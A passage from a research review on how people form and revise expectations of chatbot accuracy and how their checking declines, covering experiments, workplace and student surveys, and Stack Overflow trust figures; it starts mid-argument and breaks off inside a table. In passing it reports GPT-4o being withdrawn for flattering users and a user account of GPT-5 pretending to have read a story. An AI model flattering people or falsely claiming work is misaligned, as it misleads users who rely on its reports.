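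Anthis and colleagues found that people responded only modestly to an AI tool's errors. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Someone who expected the success rate they had just seen, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The actual bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents, a fall of 6 cents instead of 20. They were below the expected amounts in all three cases, perhaps because participants now had to write the prompts and doubted their own skill.

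People may also respond differently to success depending on its source. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of results and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised expectations most when people thought a human had produced it. Jones and colleagues found the reverse, but their human advisers were untrained.

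### What people infer from a single answer

Most users see a chatbot answer one question and have to guess how it would do on a different one, rather than working through ten similar questions in a row. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, maths and reasoning puzzles.

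For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the chatbot's answer to the first didn't change people's expectations for the second. To find pairs where it did, the researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry made people likely to revise their expectations for a question about metabolism. A right answer to a simple question about colours had little effect on their expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

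Vafa and colleagues then used this predictor to estimate how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers had equal weight. It scored worst when the scoring assumed that users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would be right. The researchers concluded that larger models can induce false confidence.

That conclusion rests on a tiny difference. At the 99% setting, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. This doubt was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model, so people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance on questions it was going to fail, and Alpaca about 61%. I find the general level more informative than the ranking, because it was about the same for all eight models and shows that one answer gave people little warning of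 where any of them would fail. However, these were predicted beliefs about models from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication with the models of 2025 and 2026. Vafa and colleagues expected that people might generalise differently as they came to understand the technology.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people assume what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which would explain some of these errors. On 414 school maths problems, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 did no better on problems humans found easy than on those they found hard. Participants nevertheless expected it to do better on the easy ones, and lost more confidence in it when it failed on an easy problem than on a hard one.

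Experience only partly corrected this. In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had solved it. The AI was right on 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans were right on 78% and 23%. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 55% of people ended up choosing that policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are uncertain.

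The kind of mistake also mattered in a more natural setting, when Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents equally useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some answers were on the right subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy, while others were bizarre. The bizarre answers reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the on-topic ones did. Later, 39% of those who had seen bizarre answers chose a link to the chatbot over parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

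Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result but didn't find one. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, so the pattern of errors was easy to notice. Perhaps people tolerate odd weaknesses if they can tell where the weaknesses are.

### When the model changes

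All these experiments kept the AI's accuracy stable, but companies replace and modify chatbots while people are using them, which can make long experience a disadvantage. Suppose a user has seen 200 answers from a model that was right 80% of the time, and a new version is right 95% of the time. If the user gives every answer equal weight, old or new, they will expect about 83% accuracy after 50 more answers. Someone who also starts at 80%, but whose belief has the weight of only ten answers, will expect 92.5%. If accuracy instead falls from 95% to 80%, the experienced user will expect 92% and the less experienced one 82.5%.

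An experienced user could avoid this by giving old evidence less weight after an update, but they would have to know that something had changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a user's understanding of a system can stay anchored to an earlier version, whether the update changes the model, the interface or the data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that users may defer to an updated system merely because it is newer. It also describes earlier findings that people and AI perform substantially worse together after an update, then recover as users relearn the system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

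Users may have to revise their beliefs about a chatbot's accuracy when the model changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the update after a week because the model flattered people excessively, so anyone who had adjusted to that version had to adjust back. A model can also improve on average but get worse at the task a particular user knows best. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less prone to hallucination that August, but many users complained about it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes one from a user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction and reported that GPT-5 hallucinated twice in one session and pretended to have read the story.

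Other users, in posts analysed by *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), said GPT-4o's removal wiped out the effort they had put into fitting it to their work. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) counted 499 comments, 2.23% of its sample, that explicitly reported disappointed expectations, often in phrases such as "Used to work better". The share of comments raising concerns about accuracy rose by 0.87 percentage points after GPT-5's release. These studies record what people chose to post, and disappointed users have more reason to post than contented ones. They are also weak evidence about calibration, because a complaint that a model has got worse may be wrong.

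The best experiment on how people adapt to a better model concerns skill rather than trust. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Participants used either DALL-E 2 or a version of its successor, DALL-E 3, but did not know which. When the researchers reran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 users achieved. The rest came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

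People who keep their old habits can therefore miss much of the benefit of an upgrade, although participants adapted within about ten attempts when they could compare each picture with the target. The experiment doesn't show how quickly experienced users change their habits, because nobody in it switched models midway. Someone who stopped asking a chatbot for legal citations after it invented one may never find out that a later version gets them right.

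Improvement can also mislead people in the other direction. In a theoretical model by Dreyfuss and Raux, people who judge AI by human standards of difficulty adopt an improving system too late, then use it even for tasks that humans still do better. Few studies have examined how real users' expectations respond to chatbot updates, and none of those described here both measured the same people's expectations before and after an update and compared them with each version's accuracy.

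## Survey evidence that confidence in AI goes with less checking

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and often the answers too. Surveys can reach people doing their own work, with deadlines and bosses, but researchers must rely on people's own accounts of what they did. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of such work from 319 people in office and professional jobs who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35.

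### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Each participant described three real tasks, if possible one in which the AI created something, one in which it provided information and one in which it gave advice. Lee and colleagues explained what they meant by critical thinking, with examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. They then asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they had thought critically during each task, and asked them to explain their answer. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks.

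For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Separate questionnaires measured their general trust in generative AI and their tendency to reflect on their work.

Lee and colleagues analysed the yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes while holding the others constant. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Each coefficient converts into a number that multiplies the odds:

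**odds multiplier = e^coefficient**

The table applies this to a task with a 60% chance of a yes (odds of 1.5). The p-values are adjusted for the many associations the researchers tested.

| Change in one factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplier | 60% becomes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, 1 point higher | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% | < 0.001 |
| Confidence in oneself, 1 point higher | 0.26 | 1.30 | 66% | 0.026 |
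| Confidence in evaluating output, 1 point higher | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% | 0.046 |
| Tendency to reflect, 1 standard deviation higher | 0.52 | 1.68 | 72% | < 0.001 |
| General trust in AI, 1 standard deviation higher | −0.01 | 0.99 | 60% | 0.967 |

Each extra point of confidence in the AI therefore halved the odds that someone reported thinking critically. People who were more confident in themselves reported it more often, though the evidence is weaker. General trust in AI made no difference once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the specific task. Opinion polls usually measure only general trust, so they may be little help in predicting whether people check a particular answer.

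Participants also compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. The activities came from Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. For the first five, participants reported less effort with AI in 69% to 79% of the tasks where the activity was relevant, and more effort in about 4% or 5%. For evaluation, which includes checking quality, they reported less effort in 55% of tasks and more effort in 16%. Confidence in the AI was most strongly associated with effort on evaluation, where each extra point of confidence went with a rating 0.23 points lower on the five-point effort scale. Each extra point of self-confidence went with a rating 0.10 points higher.

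Lee and colleagues describe a shift in work from gathering information to verifying it, from producing material to adapting the AI's version to its purpose, and from doing a task to overseeing it. A nurse checked a leaflet written by ChatGPT for newly diagnosed diabetics against her hospital's guidelines. Someone who directs concerts rejected suggested pieces that were too American for the local setting. In all, 114 participants (36%) described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 (7%) described checking sources the AI had cited.

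Such a shift can happen even if people check less overall. Suppose a report used to take 50 minutes to write and 10 to check, and now takes 5 to produce with AI and 8 to check. Checking has grown from 17% of the total time to 62%, but the worker spends two fewer minutes on it.

### Reasons for not checking

The most common reason participants gave for not thinking critically was that they trusted or relied on the AI, which 83 of them (26%) mentioned. Another 55 considered the task trivial, such as writing a social media post, and 44 lacked time. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. Eleven said that checking was not their responsibility, including one who wrote marketing copy that colleagues would verify.

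Several of these reasons fit the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, because an error in a trivial post does little harm and checking takes time that a busy worker can't easily spare. But 58 participants said they had trouble checking the answers, often because they didn't know the subject. Their checks might have found few errors, but that wouldn't show that errors were rare. Some people also doubted their ability to write a legal letter or correct grammar, and accepted the AI's version by default.

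Some of the trust came from experience. One participant said that ChatGPT usually gives good answers to straightforward factual questions. Another knew that it could make a passage sound professional and "just never thought about it". Others believed that the AI's information was always true. The first belief may be fairly accurate and the last is certainly wrong, but people who held either would report high confidence and little checking.

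Participants who did think critically often did so to avoid harm, a reason 116 of them mentioned. One pharmacist double-checked a document for her professional record because a mistake might have led to her suspension.

### Confidence without a measure of accuracy

Lee and colleagues did not score the AI's output, so their results can't show whether anyone was overconfident. Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot that corrects grammar accurately 99% of the time and summarises cases accurately 80% of the time. If she expects exactly these rates and checks only the summaries, her survey answers would show higher confidence going with less checking, even though she is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who expects 99% for both tasks and checks neither is 19 points overconfident about the summaries. The survey would record the colleague's confidence and lack of checking, but not the overconfidence.

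The researchers nevertheless conclude that generative AI encourages overreliance, although measuring overreliance requires knowing which answers were wrong. They also recognise that a lack of critical thinking is a broader problem, since someone can settle for an answer that is correct but mediocre.

It is also uncertain whether confidence causes people to check less. An easy task could make people confident and also give them less reason to check. Checking may lower confidence when it exposes errors, and people who remember skipping a check may rate the AI more highly to justify skipping it. Each participant described three tasks, so the data could show whether the same person checks less on tasks where they trust the AI more. But the published coefficients combine differences between one person's tasks with differences between people.

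"Critical thinking" also covered much more than verification. People counted setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and making an email sound more personal, so a yes did not necessarily mean they had checked whether anything was true. Lee and colleagues asked about actions that reveal critical thinking because, they acknowledge, it is hard to observe in oneself. They also point out that someone who uses an answer unedited may have judged it carefully first.

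They are similarly cautious about interpreting reports of reduced effort. A person who reports less effort may have done the same thinking with help, handed the thinking to the AI, done less thinking overall, or confused an easier task with easier thinking. Less effort can also be the right response to a reliable tool.

The regression did not include how often or how long people had used AI, which is its most important limitation for judging the effect of experience. The finding that people who are more confident in AI check less would explain a decline in checking only if using AI also makes people more confident in it.

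### Whether frequent users trust more

Some evidence suggests that frequent users trust AI more. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The 75 who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the 40 who used it less. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

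Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than the others did (3.06 against 3.35). Frequency of use and understanding were both still associated with trust when Bouyzourn and Birch analysed them together with familiarity with language models, which made no reliable difference. But the result for understanding was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and would not have been after a strict correction for testing three factors. The students also judged their own understanding, so some of those who claimed it may simply have been more cautious people.

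A single survey can't establish Bouyzourn and Birch's claim that frequent use "increased trust". Students who trust ChatGPT have more reason to use it, and those who had a bad experience may have cut back. Some of the four students they interviewed had changed their minds, in different directions. A computer science undergraduate trusted ChatGPT more than at first because he had checked its output and found it "accurate or close enough". A postgraduate had started to trust it for gathering information, then looked up its references and found they did not exist. Both had learned from checking, and both might use ChatGPT frequently.

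The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and much less for producing citations. But their confidence in its citations had the strongest correlation with their overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. A simpler explanation is that students who think well of ChatGPT in general rate it more generously on everything, including citations. The correlation is weak evidence of overreliance because there is no record of whether the students used false citations.

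A much larger survey also links frequent use to favourable views. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, polls software developers every year. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of all respondents viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 71% of daily users. The gap between daily users and everyone else must exceed 9 points, because the 62% includes the daily users. If they made up two-thirds of respondents, for example, only 44% of the rest would have viewed AI positively.

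None of the large surveys described here relates frequency of use to checking, and combining the two findings above doesn't establish the relationship. If frequency has a correlation of 0.3 with trust, and trust has a correlation of −0.3 with checking, the correlation between frequency and checking could be anywhere from −1.00 to 0.82. Frequent users might trust a chatbot more and still check more, perhaps because they have learned quick ways to do it.

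### Rising use and falling trust among developers

Polls repeated every year seem to show change better. In 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their work, with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The table combines the two levels of trust into one figure and the two levels of distrust into another.

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust the output | Distrust it | Who seems to have answered the trust question |
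|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | – | People using AI or planning to |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 30% | People using AI |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | Everyone, including non-users |

The first row is the least certain. TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* gives 3% for high trust and 39% for some trust, but the headline of Stack Overflow's own press release, *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023), put trust at 48%.

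The drop in trust between 2024 and 2025 attracted the most attention. Stack Overflow's announcement, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), described a widening "trust gap". Tech.co's *Survey* went further, concluding that developers trust AI less "as their experience with it grows".

Much of the fall may come from a change in who answered the trust question. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered it, almost exactly the number who used AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33,244 people answered it, nearly as many as the 33,662 who answered the question about use, 21.5% of whom did not use AI. The trust results therefore seem to include non-users in 2025 but not in 2024.

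Suppose that users' opinions had not changed at all, and that every non-user distrusted AI. The results for 2025 would then have been

**trust = 78.5% × 43% ≈ 34%**

**distrust = 78.5% × 30% + 21.5% ≈ 45%**

The published figures were 33% and 46%. This case is extreme because about a quarter of the non-users planned to start using AI soon and presumably did not all distrust it. If 10% of non-users trusted the output, trust among users would have been about 39%, a fall of 4 points instead of 10.

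The decline in favourable views, from 72% to 60%, has the same problem. In 2024, the number of people who answered that question matched the number who used AI or planned to, while in 2025 nearly everyone seems to have answered. If none of the 16% of respondents in 2025 who had no plans to use AI had a favourable view, and 72% of the others still did, the total would have been 60%.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) attributes part of the fall in trust among people learning to code, from 49% to 37%, to a neutral answer, which it says was introduced in 2025. But the 2024 results already included "neither trust nor distrust", which 23% of learners chose. Including non-users could explain the whole fall among learners. If trust among learners who used AI had stayed at 49%, and one in twenty non-users trusted it, the overall figure would still have fallen to 37%.

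Stack Overflow publishes anonymized individual responses, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes. Researchers could therefore recalculate the 2025 figures for users alone to compare them more fairly with those from 2024.

High use and widespread distrust can coexist. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers by Solidity, a programming language project, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in its output. Someone who tests all generated code can rely on a tool they do not much trust. Part of the distrust may come from errors that take work to find. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time.

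### A new question in 2026

The latest wave appears to reverse the trend. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". However, Stack Overflow had replaced the question. It now asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), and offered answers that described when they trusted it:

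| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose any of the four answers that begin with "trust". A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks could well have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier without changing their mind. DORA's *Survey Questions*, used in another survey of software teams, has a scale that runs from "not at all" to "a great deal" and includes no answer that expresses distrust. The same developer might have chosen "a little" on that scale.

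The question about favourable views changed less, and its results moved much less. Favourable answers rose from 60% to 62%, and unfavourable ones from 20% to 22%. The group who answered may have changed again, but these figures are weak evidence that developers' opinion of AI changed greatly in a year.

The new answers also mix belief with behaviour. Developers who say they trust an output when it is easy to verify are mainly describing when they rely on it. We can't tell from this how often they expect the AI to be right, or even how often they do the easy check. Stack Overflow similarly presents the 93% who considered it important for AI to cite its sources as evidence of how users verify answers, but people who want a source may not open it. More directly, 16% reported visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of information in AI answers. That was fewer than the year before,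 though the drop could reflect better citations within the AI tools or a preference for checking elsewhere.

### Why a trend is not a learning curve

A poll that samples new people every year can't show that individuals learned anything, even if the question and the rules about who answers it stay the same. As use spreads, the new users usually differ from the old ones. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use AI, and 27 of them (45%) trust it. The next year, their employers persuade 20 reluctant colleagues to start using it, of whom only 2 trust it, and 3 of the original users who had distrusted AI come to trust it. Now 32 of 80 users (40%) trust AI, so trust among users has fallen by 5 points even though everyone who changed their mind became more trusting.

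The mix of countries can have a similar effect. In 2025, 56% of Stack Overflow's respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If a survey had equal numbers of respondents from these two countries one year and twice as many from Germany as from India the next, trust would fall from 39% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. The mix of occupations also matters, since people learning to code reported more trust than professional developers in both 2024 and 2025.

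Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part, and the company finds most of them through its own website, blog and email list. Their number has fallen from about 90,000 in 2023 to about 31,000 in 2026, and many developers now visit the site less for simple questions. Those who are happiest with AI's answers may have the least reason to visit and see the survey, so the sample could become more sceptical of AI even as developers in general become less so. The sample could also become less sceptical if people who dislike AI skip the survey because they are tired of answering questions about it.

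Both the tools and the respondents changed between surveys. Even if the same developers had answered every year and all of them had trusted AI more in 2026, they might have been responding correctly to better models, or their expectations might have risen faster than the models improved.

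## Why checking can decline with repetition

People can check a chatbot's answers less over time even if they trust it no more than they did at first. Suppose a user correctly believes that a chatbot is right 95% of the time. If a check takes two minutes and catches 70% of errors, only about one check in 29 finds an error, so the user spends nearly an hour checking for each error found. They notice the time each check takes immediately. When they skip a check, the answer is right 19 times out of 20, and the effects of a wrong answer may appear weeks later or never.

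Rare errors may also be harder to notice, so users begin to miss them even when they check. Eventually users may stop deciding each time whether to check and simply accept the answer. If asked, they would still say that the chatbot is right 95% of the time. Their reliance has grown while their trust and calibration have stayed the same. In the pessimistic account described earlier, by contrast, people check less because unchecked answers have raised their trust.

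### Complacency and attention

Much of the evidence for these steps comes from people who supervise machines or search images. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automatic system less closely than its failures warrant. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator may stop watching a machine because something else is more pressing, even without trusting the machine more than before. On this view, someone who checks a chatbot's summary between meetings is at more risk of complacency than someone who has nothing else to do.

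### Missing errors because they are rare

Wolfe and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on rare targets in 2005. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images they searched contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes later studies that found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards.

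Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, but they needed much more evidence before reporting a target. Professionals, such as radiologists, did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be smaller than their average estimate, because small studies tended to have the most extreme results and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

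A chatbot user who skims answers for anything odd faces a similar decision. Suppose the user's suspicion varies from answer to answer along a bell curve and averages three standard deviations higher for false answers than for right ones. The user checks an answer when suspicion passes a threshold. The table shows what happens with 10,000 answers, 100 of them false, when the threshold is halfway between the two averages and when it is one standard deviation above that midpoint.

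| Threshold | False answers missed | Right answers queried | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| Higher | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The user can tell errors from correct answers equally well in both rows, yet the share of errors missed rises about as much as it did in Wolfe's experiment. The higher threshold also makes sense in many situations. With it, the user misses 24 more errors but makes 600 fewer needless queries, so it is a mistake only if a missed error is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless query.

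Caruso and colleagues found that people who learned after every image whether they had been right raised their threshold for reporting a target more than people who got no feedback, probably because they kept receiving confirmation that nothing was there. In some related experiments, people who sorted items one at a time without feedback lowered their threshold as targets became rarer, reporting more borderline cases. Most chatbot users get little feedback, so the effect may be weaker among them than in the laboratory. A programmer who sees test results within seconds gets frequent feedback, which may improve their calibration but also make them slower to suspect any particular piece of code.

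Mind wandering, rather than a raised threshold, may be the main cause of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to drifting attention. People whose minds wander can miss an error they would otherwise have recognised easily. However, these experiments all used images, and people often find a false statement by consulting another source, which is a different task from searching an image.

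### Less checking within one session

In experiments with AI assistants, checking has declined over an hour or two. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos in three rounds. By the third round, 10% fewer participants with an AI assistant watched the relevant part of a short video before answering, and 15% more went straight to the AI with the question. For long videos, the figures were 6% and 17%.

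A minority of participants seem to have noticed when something was wrong with the answers, even as the group as a whole moved towards asking the AI directly. With short videos, 15.7% of people whose assistant gave deceptive answers asked it first and then checked the video, compared with 7.9% of those with a helpful assistant.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that users checked less and trusted more as they worked. Thirteen people corrected plans for teams of AI agents, with help from a language model, in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. They examined intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted results that looked plausible. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, which is plausible in sessions that long, but they observed only a few people and did not test that explanation separately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026),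 a post arguing for one of the company's products, reports that users approve almost all routine permission requests and that reviewers in a company test caught fewer dangerous ones as sessions went on.

### Delegation without a rise in trust

Few studies measure trust and willingness to delegate after every task. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) did so with 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, four-fifths of them in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. After each answer, they saw a response that the researchers presented as the AI's and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether they would reject the AI's help in summarising a similar video, use it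 and check the output, or delegate the job fully.

Over the 392 trials, students chose to check 59% of the time, rejected help 29% of the time and delegated fully 12% of the time. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Even with trust held constant, each further task multiplied those odds by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45). Trust itself showed no such trend over the session.

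An odds ratio of 1.22 per task multiplies the odds by about 3.3 over the six steps from the first task to the seventh. That would raise a student's chance of delegating fully from 12% to 31%. The uncertainty also compounds, so the confidence interval for the last task runs from 13% to 56%.

Chiatti and colleagues offer three explanations but could not distinguish between them: students may have learned the task, become more comfortable with AI help, or grown tired. They treat the result as exploratory. The videos came in the same order for 31 of the students, so a trend over tasks could partly reflect differences between videos. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the estimate, which was 1.24, but the lower end of its confidence interval was then 1.00.

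The result is also weaker evidence about checking than about delegation. A student who moved from rejecting help to using it with a check counted as delegating more, even though that student didn't plan to skip any checks. And the students stated intentions about a future task, with nothing to gain or lose from the choice. The study does show a change in what people were willing to delegate that tracking only trust would have missed.

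### Trust and self-confidence while writing

People may also delegate more to chatbots because they have less confidence in their own ability. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 recent users of language models to write an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own (their self-efficacy).

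Trust rose by 0.111 points per turn and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. Participants averaged fewer than five turns, so both measures changed by about half a point over the session. Park and colleagues suggest that users count every fluent passage as a success for the model, while getting little confirmation of their own ability. An essay also has no single correct answer that could reveal a failure.

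The researchers classed trust as stable in 76.5% of participants, but this is weak evidence that reliance can grow while trust stays the same. They counted only changes of at least two points, and the stable group started at an average of 6.0 out of 7, so most of them had no room to rise that far. Trust rose mainly among people who had started lower, at 4.0 on average.

The link between self-efficacy and reliance is more informative. Self-efficacy fell by two points or more in 27.5% of participants. These people asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose self-efficacy stayed stable, and their finished essays shared more wording and ideas with its output. The researchers found no such difference between the essays of people whose trust rose and those whose trust was stable. Lee and colleagues similarly found that office workers who were less confident in themselves reported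 less critical thinking.

Letting the model rewrite their essay could have made people feel less capable, so falling self-efficacy may not have caused the copying. Park and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone checked the model's claims. About a fifth of participants said the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices, so people may behave somewhat differently when they aren't asked for ratings.

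### Habit or a sensible response to reliability

Checking less can also be the right response to a chatbot that makes few errors, as the earlier rule for when a check pays implies. Lijo gives a formula for how much a worker with accurate beliefs should check. With the costs in the earlier example, where checking stops paying below an error rate of about 0.85%, the best policy is

**checking time per draft = 5 minutes × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)**

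When 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each one for 12.3 minutes. If a better model lowers the error rate to 2%, the worker needs only 4.3 minutes per draft. Checking time falls by about two-thirds, but errors get through in 0.85% of drafts in both cases. If another worker makes the same cut out of habit while 10% of drafts still contain errors, errors get through in about 4.2% of drafts, five times as many. Both workers would have the same record of time spent checking.

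Evidence from real workplaces is often ambiguous in this way. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. The researchers note that this could be complacency, or that experienced users could be concentrating on the passages most likely to be wrong. Checking less could also bring someone who had been checking too much closer to the best policy. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on diagnostic aids as the aids become more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies.

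Habit can also sustain checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, two-thirds of whom used chatbots daily. Most (67%) agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers, but the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Pyae concludes that frequent users check as a matter of routine, however much they trust the answers. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may overstate how often they check. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, which chance could still explain. A weak link between trust and checking is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely in this group.

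To separate habit from good judgement, researchers would need to record each check, score the answers and ask users how often they expect errors. A decline in checking while accuracy stays constant would not be enough to show that habit is the cause. New users have good reason to check more than the error rate alone justifies, because they also learn about the chatbot from each check, and they can sensibly check less once they know it better.

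A better test would change the situation after checking has declined. If researchers made errors more serious, or told users that a new version makes twice as many errors, people who had been weighing the effort of checking against its benefits would immediately check more, while people acting out of habit would keep checking as little as before. A few hours' rest should restore checking that had declined through fatigue, but would do less to change a habit.

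Researchers could also plant known errors among the answers and measure how many of them users catch. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a similar technique as a way to reduce missed targets in visual search. Researchers would have to plant only a few errors, because each one makes errors more common and could restore the vigilance whose decline the study is meant to measure.

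## Students followed over weeks and months

Students are easier to follow than most chatbot users because they work on the same tasks in the same weeks, teachers grade their work, and a semester has natural points for repeat surveys. But few researchers have recorded what students expected of a chatbot, what they checked, and whether its answers were right.

### Three waves at a German institute

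*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, conducted over about six months with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants described their use of AI, rated its reliability from 1 to 8 and worked on the same four maths problems, using ChatGPT if they wished.

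The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% in wave 1 to 63.8% in wave 2 and 95.7% in wave 3. The average reliability rating rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and was 4.9 in wave 3. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3%. The "systematic accuracy decline" from 95.2% to 47.8% reported in the abstract is the difference between the easiest and hardest problems in wave 3, not a decline over time.

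The table shows accuracy on each problem and the gap between the share of people who thought their solution was correct and the share who were right. Nobody used ChatGPT on the easiest problem in wave 1, so the researchers did not calculate a gap for it.

| Problem | Correct, waves 1 / 2 / 3 | Gap in points, waves 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of 150 | 100% / 90.3% / 95.2% | – / 9.7 / 4.8 |
| Right-angled triangle | 85.0% / 95.5% / 81.0% | 3.9 / −3.2 / 12.8 |
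| Probability of two draws | 65.0% / 55.0% / 66.7% | 27.9 / 23.9 / 21.5 |
| Maximising profit under constraints | 50.0% / 46.7% / 47.8% | 13.6 / 34.6 / 46.0 |

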